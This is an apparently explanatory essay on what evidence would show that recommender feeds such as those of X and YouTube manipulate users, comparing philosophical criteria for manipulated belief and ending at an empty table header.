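# How to establish whether recommender systems actually manipulate their users

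## What it means to be manipulated, and why a manipulative system does not prove it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and they order much of what people see on Amazon, Netflix and Spotify. Critics often call them manipulative. This can mean that the system, or the company behind it, tries to influence people in a manipulative way, or that people end up with beliefs, desires or habits that count as products of manipulation. Evidence of the attempt is not by itself evidence of the result, though much of the public argument treats it as if it were.

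### How a recommender works

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large platform to describe, because the company has published much of its code. When a user opens the For You feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts their number at about 1,700 in the 2025 code. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others come from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has responded to before. Machine-learning models then predict how the user will react to each candidate. Filters drop posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that other models flag as unsafe, and a last step adds advertisements.

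To put the posts in order the software needs a single number for each. It multiplies the predicted probability of every kind of reaction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is a forecast about the user, and each w is the platform's decision about how much that reaction counts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the weights from X's 2023 release as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. With invented probabilities, a post likely to start an argument (2% chance of a reply, 5% of a repost, 20% of a like) scores 0.42, and a pleasant post (0.5%, 10% and 40%) scores about 0.37, so the argumentative post ranks higher. In August 2026 X published weights with the reply cut to 5.0. If the other two weights stayed the same, the scores would become 0.25 and about 0.33, and the pleasant post would rank higher, although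 nothing about the user or the posts had changed.

Some weights are negative. In the description that X (2026) published with its code in May, a high predicted chance that the user will block, mute or report the author lowers a post's ranking. X also explains that the model bases its predictions on the user's engagement history, which includes what they have liked, replied to and shared. Each of these reactions therefore becomes part of the input to later rankings.

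Other platforms work similarly, with additions. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified scoring formula that adds points for likes, comments, shares and viewing time and subtracts them for probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. Brown also illustrates how little a recorded reaction reveals. Someone who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds may enjoy such videos. They may also have found the video eye-catching but think watching it was a waste of time, or hated it, or stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking to them. The recommender receives the same signal in every case, as does anyone who later tries to work out from the platform's records what happened to the user.

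### When an influence is manipulative

In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* (2020), the philosopher Michael Klenk developed an account of manipulative action with feeds in mind. Its two conditions are that the influencer aims to get a person to behave in some way by some method, and that the influencer disregards whether the method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for behaving that way. Klenk calls this directed but careless influence. The manipulator may take great care over the method, but is careless in the sense of making no effort to choose one because it shows the person why the behaviour makes sense.

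In one of his everyday examples, an advertising manager shows clips of a detergent's superior cleaning power and does not care that no evidence supports it. In another, a school board rearranges the cafeteria so that pupils pick healthier food. In a third, a mother promises her son chocolate tomorrow if he goes to bed now. All of them act manipulatively on this account, although the pupils and the boy probably have good reasons to do what the adults want. Manipulation, on this view, requires neither deception nor harm. By contrast, someone who says you should stop smoking because experts agree it causes cancer is persuading you, even if you take nothing in, because they mean to give you a reason.

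Klenk accepts that the account covers more behaviour than people usually call manipulation. The chocolate case is the most doubtful of the three, since a promised treat is itself a reason to go to bed, and in a footnote Klenk treats trades as less manipulative than nudges (ways of steering a choice without removing options). He keeps the concept nearly morally neutral, holding that manipulative influence is worse than the alternative, other things being equal, but may still be justified.

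To apply the definition to software, Klenk borrows a model from Christopher Burr, Nello Cristianini and James Ladyman, who treat the exchange between a program and its user as a repeated game. The program makes a move, such as recommending a video, and the user's response both discloses something about the user and determines the program's payoff. If that payoff is the probability of a click, then the program aims at clicks, and the first condition holds. On the second condition, Klenk thinks a system could not pursue maximum engagement (the clicks, replies and viewing time that platforms record) while also intending to reveal the user's reasons for engaging, because the aim of maximising displaces the aim of revealing reasons.

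Klenk tests this against an awkward case. The nutrition app Cronometer emails its customers to explain that people who log an activity in their first week usually keep using the app, which looks like giving a reason. He answers that if the app sends the explanation only because explanations happen to work, its aim is still to use whatever works.

"Crowds out" is probably too strong. Klenk argues that nobody can intend two incompatible things at once, such as leaving a room and staying in it, but raising engagement and showing people reasons are not incompatible in that way. A feed could filter posts for informativeness and then rank them by predicted replies. Still, a system built only for engagement will favour the clickable post when it differs from the informative one, and this weaker claim is enough for Klenk's purpose. Later statements of the view fit this reading. *Ethics of generative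 AI and manipulation* (2025) counts influence as manipulative when it aims to be effective and the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of means. *Rethinking Manipulation*, a short summary of the same position, uses YouTube's "watch next" algorithm as its example.

Brown quotes the claim that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement", and the penalties for clickbait and poor news in his sample formula support it. Such penalties remove some bad reasons for watching, but they do not make the ranking of what remains an attempt to show users good reasons. Klenk's verdict therefore looks reasonable for the engagement-predicting core of a feed. It is harder to be confident about a whole platform. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in X's code where the running system depends on models, services, lists or settings that are missing from the release, and the parts that decide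 filtering and ranking were among the hardest to inspect.

### Can software without intentions manipulate?

The obvious objection to the claim that recommender systems manipulate their users is that software does not intend anything. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, trace the force of this objection to an example by the philosopher Marcia Baron, in which someone apologises for manipulating another person without realising it. The apology sounds odd, which suggests that manipulating is something people do on purpose. Many philosophers therefore hold that a manipulator must be capable of intentions, and some require a specific intention, such as getting the victim to violate a norm of good belief. Others require much less. Kate Manne, for example, allows that people can manipulate unwittingly.

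Klenk replied in 2020 that a recommender's behaviour exhibits intention-like states, such as aims, and that those suffice. He also made a more ambitious argument. A recommender picks up correlations, for instance that users aged 25 to 30 tend to be interested in travel and to like new experiences, but it has no grasp of what would be a reason for any of them to travel. A system cannot aim to reveal what it cannot grasp, so its dealings with people may be manipulative by necessity. Two years later, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) was no longer sure, and his doubt seems right. The inability to care about reasons might make software manipulative, or it might mean that software can be neither manipulative nor non-manipulative, much as a thermostat is neither honest nor dishonest.

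One way around the problem is to look at the people who build and run the system, since they do have intentions. Klenk suggests inferring these from business models and companies' stated aims. He quotes Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, who said in 2017 that the thinking behind such applications was about consuming as much of users' time and attention as possible. But Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude that nobody can identify in many cases of algorithmic curation. One chapter in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, edited by Jongepier and Klenk, goes further and treats manipulation through engagement maximisation as an emergent phenomenon, closer to collective action than to the plan of any single agent.

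A view of manipulation that requires no intention also has a problem. Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and colleagues defend such a view in *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, but they begin by admitting a counterexample to its simplest version. Someone's behaviour floods a man called Daniel with a desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. That person has changed Daniel's desires in a way that bypasses his reasoning, but has not manipulated him. A workable view has to allow that an algorithm can manipulate people without implying that this person manipulated Daniel.

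### Supply side and output side

Klenk uses "supply side" for evidence about what the influencing system or its makers aim at, such as code, ranking weights, business models and founders' remarks. The "output side" is evidence about effects on users. Because his definition depends on aims, Klenk argues in the 2020 chapter that research into manipulative action online has to examine the supply side, which he thought scholars had neglected in favour of effects.

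Someone can therefore act manipulatively without influencing anyone. Klenk calls manipulation a "success term", which is confusing at first, because the success consists only in intending a directed and careless influence. The target need not fall for it, and he remarks that there can be very bad manipulators. His conclusion that some software agents "manipulate human users" is therefore easy to misread, since by his definition it means only that they attempt to. A feed could meet that definition without ever changing a user's beliefs, desires or actions.

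Klenk acknowledges the gap explicitly in footnotes. His account of manipulative action leaves open what it takes for an action to be manipulated, which may involve further conditions. He regards research on the output side as crucial for finding out whether such software really does manipulate the people who use it. The chapter does not claim that feeds manipulate their users in the sense that users have been changed, so citing it for that conclusion is a mistake.

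The word "manipulation" makes the mistake easier because it can name either what the manipulator does or the state in which the other person ends up. Klenk's 2022 chapter draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking's observation that many nouns ending in "-ion" are ambiguous in this way between a process and its result. Distinguishing these two meanings gives four possible cases.

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago wants to destroy Othello's marriage. He plants a handkerchief that Othello gave his wife, Desdemona, among another man's belongings, and Othello concludes that she has betrayed him and kills her. Iago acts manipulatively, and Othello's belief, rage and violence are manipulated behaviour. Even if Desdemona had been unfaithful, and the belief therefore true, Othello could still complain that he had come to it in the wrong way. A manipulated belief can look exactly like any other from the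 outside because the difference is in how it arose.

A manipulative attempt can also fail to manipulate the person. A feed might keep offering inflammatory clips to a user who scrolls past them, unmoved. More importantly for research, a person can change their behaviour in the way the influencer wanted without being manipulated, so measuring that change does not settle the question. Martin Wilkinson, who teaches politics at the University of Auckland, describes a water bill that told him how much water an average household of each size used. He supposes that some customers cut back just to conform, and one might think they were manipulated. Wilkinson saw that his household was above the average, looked for a leak, found one and fixed it. His consumption fell, as a sender trying to reduce water use would have wanted, but through ordinary reasoning. If the sender cared only about consumption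 and not at all about reasons, sending the bill would have been manipulative in Klenk's sense, but Wilkinson would still not have been manipulated.

Whether someone can be manipulated without a manipulator is contested. Klenk's 2022 chapter describes someone who is led through more and more far-right videos on YouTube and ends up believing that the Democrats stole the 2020 American election. Klenk holds that this person may have been manipulated even if no engineer wanted this and the software has no aims in any serious sense, because an injustice explains the belief. He supports this by imagining a version of Othello in which Iago turns out to be a machine, and argues that whatever is wrong with Othello's belief is still wrong. Wilkinson disagrees, since for him manipulation requires an agent who wants to control someone else's beliefs or actions. On his view, the YouTube viewer may have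 been misled or badly served, but was not manipulated unless somebody was trying to control them. Establishing manipulation therefore requires evidence about users on either view, but only Wilkinson's also requires supply-side evidence.

The remaining case has neither. In Klenk's example, Othello comes to the same false belief through a bad dream or the onset of insanity, and Iago is honest. The outcome is just as terrible, but nobody would call it manipulation. Similarly, a person might believe a false rumour after reading a friend's sincere post in a feed that lists the newest posts first. False beliefs and harm alone are therefore poor evidence of manipulation.

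Wilkinson had made part of this point earlier. Klenk credits him with warning, in a 2013 discussion, against assuming too quickly that people who act manipulatively succeed in manipulating anyone. His reason was practical, that social science is difficult. It is hard to show that a given kind of influence had the effect its author hoped for on real people, who are subject to many other influences, and knowing what kind of influence it was does not establish that effect.

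### What a claim about users has to establish

A recommender has manipulated its users only if something in them changed, the recommender caused the change, and the way it did so counts as manipulation.

A viewer who believes the election was stolen may have believed it before ever opening YouTube, and the videos may not have changed anything. Or the belief may be new, but the recommender may have had little to do with it. The viewer may have heard the story from relatives and then looked for videos about it, in which case the recommender only showed what any search would have found.

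To establish whether a recommender caused an outcome, researchers have to compare it with a baseline, which is the situation without the recommender or with a different one. The treatment effect is the difference between the outcome under the recommender and the same outcome under the baseline. If 30% of users with an algorithmic feed come to believe a rumour, and 26% of otherwise similar users do so with a feed that shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, the treatment effect is four percentage points. Li and Gao point out, in discussing X's ranking, that asking what a component of the recommender does means asking what would have happened to the same content under a modified one. Nobody observes that alternative directly for the same user at the same moment, so researchers have to construct it, and a poor choice of baseline can create a false effect or hide a real one.

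A sound comparison can show that the feed changed users' beliefs, but not how. Some of the users behind those four percentage points may have read a detailed report in their feed, weighed it and made an honest mistake. Others may have absorbed the rumour through repetition, and would reject the belief if they knew how they had acquired it. The treatment effect would be the same whatever the mix. To tell these users apart, an investigator needs a criterion for manipulated behaviour. Philosophers disagree about whether it should depend on an injustice behind the change, what the person would endorse on reflection, or whether the person was responding to reasons.

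## Choosing a criterion for manipulated behaviour

The YouTube viewer who comes to believe that the Democrats stole the 2020 American election is a good test case for the competing criteria. In this example, the viewer, Ruth, had no settled view when she started watching, and a well-designed experiment has shown that she would not believe this without the recommendations. The recommender has therefore changed her belief, but it may or may not have manipulated her.

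An investigator has to decide what would count as manipulation before looking at the evidence. Otherwise, after finding that a user changed her mind, the investigator could easily pick whichever definition leads to the more interesting conclusion. Philosophers have proposed several criteria, but most describe what manipulators do, so they need some adapting before they apply to the person being manipulated.

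### Bypassed reason

One idea is that a belief or choice is manipulated if it came about without the person's reasoning playing any part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which its author revised in March 2026, illustrates this with subliminal advertising. If a hidden message urging people to drink Coke really could send them to the fridge, hardly anyone would hesitate to call them manipulated. (The entry adds that popular accounts of such techniques almost certainly exaggerate them wildly.)

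Taken literally, this criterion excludes too much. In the entry's example, Irving wants Tonya to change her plans and might try any of ten tactics, including guilt trips, nagging, sulking and making her doubt her own judgment. People ordinarily call these manipulation, yet Tonya can still reason, weighing her guilt or Irving's moods against what she wanted to do. Othello is an even harder case because, as Klenk points out, he could reach his belief about Desdemona by purely rational steps, seeing the handkerchief and drawing the conclusion it seems to support.

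People rely on quick reactions all the time and are often right to, as when someone jumps back without deliberating at the sound of a car horn. So the emotional or automatic thinking that some philosophers look for instead is not enough to show manipulation.

Bypassing someone's reason is not enough for manipulation either, as Daniel's case showed. In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a stranger at dinner sets off his desire to get drunk by happening to look like his former partner. In a longer paper, "Manipulative Machines", Pepp and colleagues add the condition that a thing's features or behaviour manipulate people only if they are present partly because they tend to influence people in that way. The stranger doesn't meet this condition, because the stranger's face would look the same whatever effect it had on Daniel.

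Their contrasting case is an invented Instagram algorithm, trained on watch time and clicks on advertisements, that ends up showing Americans videos urging insurrection alongside gun advertisements. Some users like the videos, others find them repulsive but engrossing, and both groups keep watching. The engineer did not expect this, but part of the reason the algorithm shows these videos is that they get people to watch more than they would have rationally chosen to. This account is intention-free because it refers only to what explains the algorithm's behaviour.

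Graff thinks the account is an improvement but objects that nobody can explain the outputs of a deep neural network well enough to apply it. That may be too pessimistic. Without tracing the network's individual weights, an investigator can find out that it promotes a video because similar users kept watching it, just as a dog trainer can know that a dog sits because it has been given biscuits for sitting.

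Ruth's case raises a different difficulty. The recommender promoted the videos because viewers like her kept watching. Those viewers' beliefs affected the ranking only if believers went on to watch more. On a strict reading of the condition, Ruth's hours of viewing may count as manipulated, while her belief is only a by-product. To show that the belief itself was manipulated, an investigator would need evidence that the videos ranked well because they convinced people, and that they did so by bypassing people's reasoning.

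### Covert steering through a weakness

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. The weakness may be one that most people share, such as a tendency to go along with the crowd, or specific to one person, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money.

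They contrast two advertisements. The first gives a doctor's contact details on a health website and is harmless. The second is for a psychiatrist and is manipulative, because it reaches only people whom the software classes as likely to be depressed, at the hours when they probably feel worst. They also cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents that said the company could tell when teenagers felt "overwhelmed" or "a failure". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at teenagers.

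The definition fits the common experience of feeling manipulated. When people know about an influence, they can usually take it into account in their decisions. Someone who later discovers a hidden influence realises that they did not understand their own reasons at the time.

As it stands, the definition requires intent, so it would exclude Ruth's case if nobody meant to influence her beliefs. But it also contains a usable criterion for the affected person, which is that something acted on a weakness of hers and she neither knew this nor could easily have found out.

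Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2021), argues that manipulation can be completely open. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, a worker tries to get a recovering alcoholic, his rival for a promotion, to start drinking again. He drinks in front of him, offers him drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, without hiding his reason.

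Susser and colleagues suspect that in cases of this kind the manipulator has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. They also argue that knowing one is a target is not enough to cancel the effect, because one would have to understand who is behind the influence, what they are doing and why. This argument helps with Klenk's example of Zaire, an online marketing expert who had not planned to have children. As she approaches thirty, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products, recognises the targeting, and begins to have doubts anyway. Although she understands the technique, she may not understand its effect on her.

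Marianne, a moderate Republican in the same paper, is harder to explain away. She believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up strong feelings about one's own side, and she knows that the radicals she follows want to play on her emotions. After browsing, she resents the media and the Left more than before, even though she knows the source, method and aim of the influence. Insisting that the radicals provoked Marianne rather than manipulated her looks like a way to save the definition.

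Klenk's other objection is that, on the covertness view, an influence stops being manipulation if its target sees through it. Imagine a car salesman who tries to sell a more expensive model by appealing to the customer's pride. It seems wrong that whether this is manipulation should depend on how perceptive or lucky the customer is. Klenk also worries that the view makes victims partly responsible for failing to notice, and that it encourages governments to educate users when they should be regulating companies.

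This is a good argument about the salesman, but it is much weaker when the question is whether the customer's decision was manipulated, since that can plainly depend on what went on in the customer's mind. Klenk has some sympathy with this reply but sets it aside because his opponents were describing manipulators. They seem to have been describing targets as well. They write that *attempted* covertness is central to manipulation, and also that manipulation strictly succeeds only if the target is unaware. These remarks are consistent if the first is about the attempt and the second about its result. For someone investigating users, then, the case against requiring covertness rests mainly on people like Janice and Marianne.

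Ruth presumably knows that YouTube recommends videos. This criterion depends on whether she noticed that the suggestions had narrowed to one side of the story, and whether some weakness led to her belief, such as a tendency to trust a claim because she had heard it twenty times. Susser and colleagues observe that people stop paying attention to technology they use every day, so she could easily have missed the narrowing. If she did notice it, and discounted the repetition, she was not manipulated in this sense, even if her belief is false.

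### Lost autonomy

Autonomy means governing one's own beliefs and actions. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation is harmful because the target loses autonomy, even when the manipulator means well and the target ends up healthier or richer. They ask the reader to imagine a person whose lifelong bad habit disappears overnight. The person would be pleased, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. This view can easily be turned into a criterion, by which a belief or choice counts as manipulated if the person loses autonomy over it because of an influence. Which cases qualify then depends on the theory of autonomy used.

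Harry Frankfurt's 1971 theory concerns how a person's current desires fit together. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt writes, in a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, that such an addict can meaningfully describe what moves him as "a force other than his own". Someone still scrolling at two in the morning who wishes she would stop is in a similar position, so the theory suits viewing habits well.

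Frankfurt's criterion is much less useful for beliefs. He was writing about desires, and the nearest equivalent for Ruth is whether she stands by her belief on reflection. She does, because believing that the Democrats stole the election already means thinking it true. Even for desires, present endorsement can be misleading. Graff recalls the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who willingly puts her husband's interests and wishes before her own because she has grown up to think that she should. Her desires are consistent with one another, but it would be strange to hold her up as an example of autonomy.

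Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the fact that nobody creates their own values out of nothing, and looks at how a desire came about. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions:

- The person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
- The lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
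- The self-reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

To apply this to Ruth, the investigator considers what she would have done if someone had explained, before she formed the belief, that the software would choose her videos by predicting how long she would watch, without checking whether they were accurate. If she would have stopped watching or looked for other sources, she did not form the belief autonomously. If she would have carried on, the investigator still has to ask whether loneliness, exhaustion or the videos themselves had impaired her judgment. Ruth's own account is unreliable on either point because she now thinks the videos were true.

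Mele noticed that the third condition applies only to reflection on how a desire developed, so it doesn't rule out acquiring a desire sensibly and then clinging to it irrationally for years. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted to require rationality in the present as well. This would matter for Ruth if she had formed her belief reasonably on the evidence available and then ignored all later evidence.

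The historical test can also count behaviour as manipulated when it is not. A woman who picked up a love of gambling from her favourite uncle might have resisted it if she had foreseen it, but that does not mean he manipulated her.

Another family of theories ties autonomy to reasons. On the version Graff defends, autonomous people can act for normative reasons, meaning facts that actually count in favour of what they do, and their decisions fit their broader commitments. In his running example, Alice sees a string of photographs of her friends at parties, becomes dissatisfied with her evenings at home, clicks on an advertisement and buys tickets for a band she only vaguely likes. One such evening hardly matters, but if Alice has decided to learn French and feeds keep prompting her to spend her evenings on other things, less and less of her life reflects her own plans.

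Graff also argues that fake news makes people act on considerations that are not reasons, because a falsehood cannot count in favour of anything. This would be far too strict as a test of a single belief, since someone who misses a train because of a misprint in the timetable has acted on a falsehood without being manipulated. A more useful test is whether the person would have responded differently to different reasons. Ruth's reasoning was at work if she would have rejected the story had the videos offered visibly worse evidence, but not if she would have accepted it whatever they offered.

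Graff's main claim is about risk. He compares platforms to someone responsible for asbestos in a building, who has wronged the occupants by exposing them to danger even if nobody can show that it caused a particular person's cancer. Exposing users to risk may be enough to justify criticising or regulating a platform, but it does not show that Ruth lost any autonomy.

### Can a manipulated person still be autonomous?

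Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object to the whole approach. They take Susser and colleagues to argue that online technologies influence users manipulatively and therefore undermine their autonomy. This conclusion would follow if manipulation by definition involved a loss of autonomy. Klenk and Hancock think the connection is more like the one between bottles and plastic. Many bottles are plastic, but showing that something is a bottle doesn't establish that it is plastic.

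Klenk and Hancock's example is an app called Breakthrough, whose creator values autonomy above all else. The app reminds users of their goals, points out how other people's expectations may have shaped those goals, and gives users opportunities to revise them, partly based on what its algorithm classifies as good reasons. Cordula, an avid user, stops seeing several old friends because the friendships now seem merely conventional, and trains for a triathlon. She endorses these changes on reflection and responds well to reasons. Still, Klenk and Hancock have a "nagging sense" that she has given up too much of her life to the app, and they conclude that she seems manipulated.

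They support the example with a regress argument. If Cordula endorses eating healthily, one can ask how she came to endorse it, then whether those grounds were her own, and so on. She could have been manipulated at any point. A theory that required every step in this history to be free of manipulation would imply that nobody is autonomous, so any reasonable theory has to allow for some manipulation in an autonomous person's past.

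Defenders of the autonomy view can deny that Cordula is manipulated, because an app that shows people reasons and invites them to reconsider is close to the opposite of the careless influence that Klenk himself counts as manipulative. They can also deny that she is autonomous. Klenk and Hancock present her as passing both Christman's test and a test of responsiveness to reasons, but the story leaves out how the algorithm's idea of a good reason became hers, which is what Christman's conditions are about. The regress is also much less of a problem if autonomy comes in degrees, as Graff holds, because manipulation far back in someone's history could then reduce their autonomy a little without destroying it.

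The example is therefore less convincing than the conclusion. Even a defender who rejects the example can still make the weaker claim that manipulation usually reduces people's autonomy to some extent. Klenk and Hancock accept that this may be true and insist only that someone has to test it.

A loss of autonomy also doesn't show that someone was manipulated, because people can lose autonomy in other ways. A robber who takes a man's wallet at gunpoint coerces him rather than manipulating him, and an unwilling addict's craving may come entirely from the drug. If surveys showed that heavy users of a feed felt less in control of their lives, that alone would not be evidence that the feed had manipulated them.

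### Frustrated interests and plans

People usually complain of manipulation when it has left them worse off. A shopper buys things she does not need because a countdown clock hurried her, or pays more than she otherwise would have. This suggests that behaviour is manipulated when it goes against the person's interests, aims or plans. Klenk attributes this proposal to Barnhill and to Joel Rudinow, who wrote an early analysis of manipulation in 1978. Rudinow's view is hard to classify, however. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, reads him as saying that manipulators manoeuvre people into situations with very few options, and Klenk elsewhere cites Rudinow for the idea that manipulation is hidden.

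Klenk gives the counterexample of a nudge that keeps him from booking a transatlantic flight. He wants to live carbon-neutrally, so the nudge serves his own aim, but he would still call his behaviour manipulated. Not everyone agrees that such nudges manipulate. However, the version of *Othello* in which Desdemona really has been unfaithful supports a similar point, since Othello could want to know the truth and still object to how Iago got him to believe it. Harm doesn't imply manipulation either. In the earlier example, the bad dream that misleads Othello harms him without manipulating him.

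Ruth's case shows why this criterion can't establish manipulation. She might lose several friends because of her belief, but she might also gain new friends and a cause she enjoys. These effects could take years to become clear, and they have no bearing on how she came to hold the belief.

### An injustice behind the belief

In his 2022 chapter, Klenk proposed that behaviour is manipulated if and only if, and because, an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. He proposed this instead of looking for the fault in the manipulated person's thinking, autonomy or welfare. An injustice here is the violation of a right or entitlement, and behaviour includes beliefs and emotions as well as actions. For example, Iago violated Othello's entitlement to the truth by lying to him, and this violation explains Othello's belief in the lie, his rage and his killing of Desdemona.

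To argue that manipulation requires an injustice, Klenk removes the injustice and checks whether the manipulation disappears too. If Othello's belief comes from a bad dream, for example, nobody has manipulated him. The claim is harder to defend for mild cases, such as flirting, sulking to get a partner's attention, or manipulating a volunteer in an experiment. Klenk replies that an injustice can be trivial, and that if these really are cases of manipulation, they will involve some small injustice. That makes the claim very hard to refute. In an example from the philosopher Nathan Wildman, Iago plays chess with Othello and makes a series of moves to make him expect the attack on the wrong side of the board. Here Klenk instead concludes that Iago fooled Othello but did not manipulate him, because he kept to the rules and wronged nobody.

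The claim that an injustice is sufficient needs qualifying, because not every effect of an injustice is manipulation. Klenk discusses an example by the philosopher David Enoch in which kidnappers lock a woman in a cellar with little besides a piano. She plays to pass the time and comes to love it. The kidnapping is a grave injustice and part of the history of her passion, but nobody would say that her passion is manipulated. According to Klenk, this is because she would have developed it in similar circumstances without the injustice, for instance if a snowstorm had shut her in a cottage with a piano. For a belief or desire to be manipulated, the injustice has to be essential to how it came about.

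This works for the piano example but not clearly for Othello. If Desdemona's handkerchief had ended up among the other man's belongings by accident, Othello would have seen the same thing and might well have drawn the same conclusion. So he too might well have formed his belief in similar circumstances without the injustice, yet he is the standard example of a manipulated man. The result depends on which circumstances count as similar, and Klenk acknowledges that a full assessment would need a longer discussion of explanation than he can give.

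He finds further support in adaptive preferences. People adopt these preferences when they realise that an alternative is out of reach, and would keep them even if it came within reach, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot get are sour. More serious cases come from Martha Nussbaum's work on women in India. Vasanti, after years in an abusive marriage, thought of abuse as a normal part of a woman's life. Jayamma earned less than men for more demanding factory work and accepted that this was how things were. It is hard to explain what is wrong with such preferences using theories of autonomy, because the women may endorse them and hold them consistently. According to Klenk, Enoch answers that the preferences are not autonomous because injustice caused them.

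Klenk borrows this answer and also argues that such preferences are manipulated, as are beliefs and emotions with an unjust cause. It is not obvious that this extra step is needed. One can say that injustice has distorted what Vasanti expects from life, and that this is terrible, without adding that something manipulated her.

If manipulation requires only an injustice, it can occur without a manipulator. Klenk relies here on Miranda Fricker's concept of epistemic injustice, which means wronging people in their capacity as knowers. Before there was a shared concept of sexual harassment, many women could not fully understand what was happening to them at work or explain it to others. This was an injustice that no particular person committed. Klenk argues that technology can contribute to injustice in a similar way, because its design makes some beliefs and actions more likely than others.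 His example is a set of underpasses too low for some residents to get through to the public beach. By his account, the city's architecture manipulates the residents who stay away, though most people would say that it shuts them out.

The underpasses suggest that the account covers too much, and other cases confirm it. Suppose a court convicts a man of a crime he did not commit, and he concludes that the court is unjust. The injustice directly explains his belief, because it is his evidence. Without the wrongful conviction he would have had no reason to think badly of the court, so Klenk's explanation of the piano case does not exclude him. But he has responded as a reasonable person would. The account does not count every unjustly caused belief as manipulated, since it excludes the hostage case, but it does count some that clearly are not. To exclude this man, Klenk would have to say how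 the injustice affected his thinking, which leads back to reason and autonomy.

Whether the feed manipulated Ruth depends on which entitlement it violated. Klenk supposes that people are entitled to truth. He argues that recommenders make people more likely to believe falsehoods, which may explain why some came to think that the Democrats rigged the election, and concludes that those people were manipulated. His argument depends heavily on the supposed entitlement. If every falsehood violated it, a friend's sincere but mistaken post in a chronological feed would manipulate Ruth just as much.

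In a footnote, Klenk mentions a narrower, civic entitlement to factual information about politics from the media. This fits Ruth's case better, although someone would have to show that it binds a service that ranks other people's videos. A third possibility is that she was entitled not to be influenced by anyone who didn't care whether she could see the reasons. An engagement ranking could violate that entitlement only if some person or company behind it was capable of caring, and Klenk wanted an account that doesn't require such a person or company.

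Klenk also has a more general argument. In an unpublished experiment with Sunny Xun Liu and Jeff Hancock, participants agreed that short stories such as Othello's described manipulation, but disagreed about whether this was because the victim was deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. All the stories contained an injustice, so Klenk suggests that participants were responding to this. Otherwise, he argues, many of them must be wrong about what makes something manipulation, which would be surprising in a species that has had to detect cheats throughout its evolution. But people can recognise a grammatical sentence without being able to state the rule that makes it grammatical, so it would not be surprising if they recognised manipulation but explained it badly.

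### What to look for

None of these criteria gets every case right, and perhaps no criterion can. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the opening chapter of a recent book on manipulation, reviews the main attempts and suggests that there may be no definition that captures it. An investigator can still name a criterion in advance and report whether a case meets it. "Ruth was manipulated" is then short for a more specific claim, such as that she would have resisted if she had known how the software chose her videos. Other people can check that claim even if they prefer another criterion.

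Some criteria are easier to test empirically than others. Responsiveness to reasons is probably the most promising for beliefs, because researchers can vary the quality of the evidence that people see. Present endorsement is better suited to habits. No experiment can establish an injustice without a prior argument about what users are entitled to. The table assumes that a sound comparison has shown that the recommender changed Ruth's belief.

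| Criterion | Evidence that would satisfy it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason was bypassed | The videos changed her belief without any input from her own deliberation | She noticed the videos' evidence, weighed it and drew a conclusion from it |
| Reason was bypassed, and this effect helps explain the recommendations | As above, and the recommender promoted the videos partly because they convinced viewers in this way | The videos would have ranked just as high if they had convinced nobody |
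| Covert steering through a weakness | She did not know what was influencing her and could not easily have found out, and the effect depended on a bias, fear or mood | She understood the influence and allowed for it, or no weakness played a part |
| Autonomy lost: present endorsement | On reflection she rejects the belief, or wishes she did not want to keep watching | On reflection she stands by both |
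| Autonomy lost: personal history | Before she formed the belief, she would have resisted on learning how the software chose her videos, or something kept her from reflecting | Knowing this, and thinking clearly, she would have carried on |
| Autonomy lost: responsiveness to reasons | She would have formed the belief however weak the videos' evidence was | Weaker evidence, or a good rebuttal, would have changed her mind |
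| Interests or plans were frustrated | The belief left her worse off, or got in the way of her own aims | It left her no worse off and suited her aims |
| An injustice explains the belief | The feed violated a specific entitlement of hers, and the violation was essential to her forming the belief | She had no such entitlement, or would have formed the belief without the violation |

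## Choosing which change in the user to measure

An investigator who wants to know whether YouTube's recommendations changed Ruth's beliefs can't observe her beliefs directly. They have to infer them from things they can measure, which range from the videos on her home page to whether she voted, and some of these are much better evidence of what she believes than others.

It helps to order these outcomes by how many steps separate them from the ranking. The software directly controls which videos appear on Ruth's screen. It affects what she clicks only through what appears, and it affects her vote, if at all, through a long chain of videos, conversations and second thoughts. Other causes come in at every step, so later effects are usually harder to detect. But the outcomes that platforms log automatically come early in the chain and reveal the least about the user.

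| Outcome | How researchers record it | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
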